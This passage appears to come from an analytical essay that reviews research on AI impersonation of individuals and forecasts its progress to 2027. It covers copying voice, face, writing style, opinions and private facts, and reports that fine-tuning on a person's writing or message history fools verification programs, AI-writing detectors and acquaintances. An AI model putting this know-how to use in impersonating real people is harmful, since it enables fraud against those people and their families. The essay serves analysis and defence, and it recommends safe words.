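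Gemini 3 Pro's better score came largely from copying. It passed as the target in 32.5% of attempts, while no other model passed in more than 2.5%. It reused 743 sentences word for word from the customers' reviews, and still reused 690 when the prompt forbade copying. In the same kind of comparison, the customers' own reviews shared 58 sentences. A familiar phrase might still fool a relative, but copying doesn't help much when the message covers a topic the person has never written about.

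In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested how well models could imitate more than 400 writers in four genres, giving each model five samples per writer. The table shows how often a verification program accepted the imitations as the writers' own work.

| Genre | No samples | Five samples |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 93–94% | 95–97% |
| Emails | 85–86% | 96–97% |
| Forum posts | 49–57% | 50–66% |
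| Blogs | 8–10% | 17–21% |

The high scores for news and email are weak evidence of good imitation, because the program also accepted most texts written without any samples. The program was probably responding partly to the subject matter. Varying the number of samples from two to ten hardly changed the results.

Better instructions don't seem to help much either. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) reports that results differed little between prompting techniques, and that LUAR rejected imitations more reliably than it did real texts by other people. But more elaborate attacks can work. Gupta and Ishihara cite a 2025 experiment by Alperin and colleagues in which attacks using downloadable models fooled verification programs in up to 78% of attempts.

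### Training on an author's books

Fine-tuning has worked much better, at least for famous authors. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) covered 50 award-winning authors, including Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. Three AI models and writers from leading American graduate programs received 20 excerpts by each author and a description of the style, then imitated it in passages of up to 450 words. Readers compared a human imitation with an AI one, next to a passage by the real author.

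When the AI was only prompted, readers trained in writing preferred the human imitations in 82.7% of cases, according to *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a second paper on the same experiment. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 of the authors. After that, trained readers judged the AI passage closer to the author's style about 74% of the time, and general readers about 80%. A commercial detector of AI writing flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones.

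These readers were choosing between two imitations, so the result shows that a fine-tuned model can beat skilled human imitators, but not that readers would mistake its passage for the author's own.

The amount of an author's work had no clear relation to how often readers preferred the AI, which suggests that fine-tuning doesn't need an author's complete works. But the experiment didn't include anyone with only a few thousand words to learn from, and most people haven't written any books. Money isn't much of an obstacle, since fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author.

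### Predicting a person's answers

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. They gave a language model each person's transcript, which averaged about 6,500 words, and told it to answer questions as that person. The figures here come from a later revision of the paper that uses Claude Opus 5.5.

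Their main test was the General Social Survey, which covers subjects such as politics, religion, family and trust in institutions. They measured accuracy as the share of questions on which the simulation gave the same answer as the person. People don't always answer the same way twice, so Park and colleagues gave the participants the survey again two weeks later.

| Basis for the answers | Accuracy |
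|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts such as age, race and party | 60.4% |
| A random fifth of the interview | 67.1% |
| The whole interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the person's other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, with a smaller model fine-tuned on other participants | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

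Demographic facts were barely more useful for predicting a person's answers than giving everyone the most common answer. The interview closed about half the gap between those facts and the person's own consistency. A fifth of the interview, roughly 1,300 words, produced about three-quarters of that gain, so here too a short sample provided most of the benefit.

The simulations predicted choices in games played for real money no better than guessing the group's average choice for everyone. On a scale from 0 to 1, simulations using the interview and guesses using the group average were both off by 0.28 on average. When people repeated the games, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21.

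Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, asked for predictions further from the source data. They built "digital twins" of people from their answers to more than 500 questions, then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies. These measured 164 outcomes, including attitudes toward hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. The researchers defined accuracy as

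accuracy = 1 − (average gap between the twin's answer and the person's) / (range of the scale)

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. Correlation instead measures whether people who gave higher answers had twins who also gave higher answers.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
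| None (the model's usual answers) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The 500 answers added almost nothing to accuracy beyond the demographic facts. They raised the correlation, but a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4% of the differences between people.

These results don't necessarily contradict those of Park and colleagues. Their interviews covered many of the same subjects as the survey, while Peng and colleagues tested unfamiliar situations. Park and colleagues' simulations also did poorly at the games, which the interviews revealed less about. Three of those researchers later founded a company that develops simulations of people, so they have an interest in the method's success, although they collected the data before founding it.

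An impersonator usually can't get a two-hour interview, but might find a person's Facebook posts. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave people's posts to four models and had the models complete a personality questionnaire as each person. Adding posts didn't consistently improve the answers, and more posts didn't reliably reduce the error. GPT-4 gave fairly consistent answers when it had the person's actual personality scores, but struggled to infer the personality from posts. All four models are old, so newer ones may do better.

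### Fooling people who know the person

*IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) tested style and private knowledge together. AI systems imitated 12 people, and each person's friends, relatives and acquaintances chatted by text for three minutes with either the real person or an AI. The systems in the table could also look up facts in a summary of the person's past messages.

| Who was chatting | Judged to be the real person |
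|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a sample chat | 25.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on 500 of the person's replies | 25.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on 4,000 replies | 35.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on all available replies, up to a cap | 44.4% |
| The real person | 70.5% |

Between 500 and 4,000 replies, each doubling added about 3 percentage points. At that rate, matching the real person would take nearly 8 million replies, more than anyone writes. A stronger model would probably start higher, since Llama 3.1 8B was small even in 2024.

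Access to past messages helped most in conversations about the person's life, where it raised the fine-tuned system's average rating for humanness from 3.50 to 4.17 out of 7, compared with 5.05 for the real person. Participants could still expose the AI by asking about very recent events or where the person was at that moment. A system with web search could now answer many questions about the news, but not questions about what the person can currently see.

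### When a small sample is enough

Voice and face copying suggest that the data needed to copy a trait should collapse when three conditions hold:

- Every sample shows the trait.
- The trait varies along a limited number of dimensions, which a model can learn from other people.
- Developers can score likeness, so that they can compare designs and train for it.

A few seconds of speech meet all three conditions well enough. Those conditions come from voices and faces, so testing them requires other traits, such as writing style, opinions and private knowledge.

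| Trait | Every sample shows it | Learnable from other people | Likeness can be scored | Data needed so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | Yes for timbre, less for habits of speech | Yes, except for rare accents | Yes, though scores mostly miss rhythm | A few seconds |
| Face | Yes for appearance, no for movement | Yes for appearance | Yes | One photo |
| Writing style | Partly | Partly | Yes, by programs and readers | Books for a famous author, uncertain for others |
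| Opinions and choices | No | Partly | Yes, against the person's own repeated answers | Two hours of interview closes half the gap on a survey |
| Private facts | No | No | Yes, but only by people who know them | A source that contains the fact |

Writing style meets the conditions better than the prompting experiments suggest. Sawant found that LUAR could detect whether two sets of blog posts had the same author with an AUC of 0.76 from one post each and 0.96 from five, where 0.5 is guessing. The posts averaged about 200 words, so about a thousand words are enough to distinguish an author's style clearly. A few adjectives don't easily capture that style, though. In *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026), language models identified authors 43.3% of the time from representative samples and 33.3% from short descriptions of their style.

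LUAR can do this for bloggers even though it learned from Reddit users. It is much like the speaker encoder in Google's 2018 voice system, which learned to tell thousands of people apart and could then describe a stranger's voice. The experiments with prompting had no counterpart to Google's synthesizer, which would be a generator trained to write in thousands of styles. Chatbots may be a poor substitute because their training pushes them toward one polished style, which would explain why fine-tuning helps so much.

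Opinions meet the conditions less well. The strongest single pattern in survey answers explained 14% of the variation among Park and colleagues' participants but 43% in simulations built from demographic facts, so the model made people look much more predictable than they are.

### Could a stronger model need less?

The best argument that imitating a person will take less data from them is that people reveal more than they state. Park and colleagues found that the interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave a basis for inferring about four in ten more. A full-time student, for example, probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. A model with better knowledge of people could draw more such inferences from the same transcript. Fine-tuning on other participants' answers raised the smaller model's accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2%, so some of the information it needs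 can come from other people, as with voice cloning.

But half the questions had no clear basis in the interview, and stronger models haven't always helped. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and neither beat the older GPT-4.1. They got similar results from a summary a tenth as long as the full set of answers, so the models may have been extracting only a few general facts about each person. These experiments don't show whether a better model could use the rest of the answers or whether the rest has little to do with the new questions.

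For private facts, the limit doesn't depend on the model. If a fact *F* is unrelated to everything in a sample *S*, then

P(*F* | *S*) = P(*F*)

and a larger sample of the same kind doesn't help. Suppose a daughter asks a caller who sounds like her father for the name of the family's first dog, and the most common name belongs to 2% of dogs. An impersonator who has read everything the father published, none of it about the dog, has a 2% chance of guessing right. Three unrelated questions of this kind reduce the chance to 0.02³, or 1 in 125,000. A stronger model might use the father's age and hometown to raise each chance to 5%, but all three guesses would still succeed only once in 8,000 attempts.

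One leaked message that names the dog raises an impersonator's chance of answering that question correctly to nearly 100%. The length at fixed likeness for a private fact is therefore one sentence if the impersonator has the right one, and infinite otherwise. Years of stolen messages would let an impersonator answer many such questions.

### Forecasts for each trait

These forecasts run to December 31, 2027.

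There is about a 90% chance that leading systems will still require 1 to 30 seconds of speech to copy a voice and a single photo to copy a face. Both inputs are close to their minimum. Demand for copies that also reproduce a person's mannerisms could increase the amount required.

There is about a 55% chance that someone will publish a system that imitates the writing style of ordinary people's blog posts or product reviews from 2,000 words or fewer, without training on the person. To count, its imitations must pass an authorship-verification program at least half as often as the writer's own texts do, without copying sentences, and the developers must not have trained the system against that program. News and email don't count, because the program accepted most imitations of those even when the model had seen no samples. Most of the tools exist, but prompted models are still far from meeting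 this standard. On reviews, none passed more than 2.5% of the time except Gemini 3 Pro, which copied, and on blogs the best passed about 21% of the time. If new chatbots still score below random strangers on LUAR in late 2027, the chance should fall to about 35%.

Digital twins have about a 20% chance of reaching an average correlation of 0.35 for opinions and choices on Peng and colleagues' public test without training on the answers they have to predict. The best setup so far reached 0.23. Records of what people do might help more than records of what they say. Park and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model accurately predicted people's later behavior from a log of their everyday computer use. A similar result on this test would raise the 20% estimate considerably.

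The forecast for private knowledge depends on what the impersonator has collected. If researchers repeat the three-minute chat test with a model released in 2026 or later, there is about a 65% chance that an AI with the person's full message history will come within ten percentage points of the real person's pass rate. The chance is about 15% if the AI has only public posts. Impersonators would have full message histories more often if leaks became more frequent, and less often if people deleted old messages. A family safe word chosen in person and never written down would protect against both kinds of impersonation.
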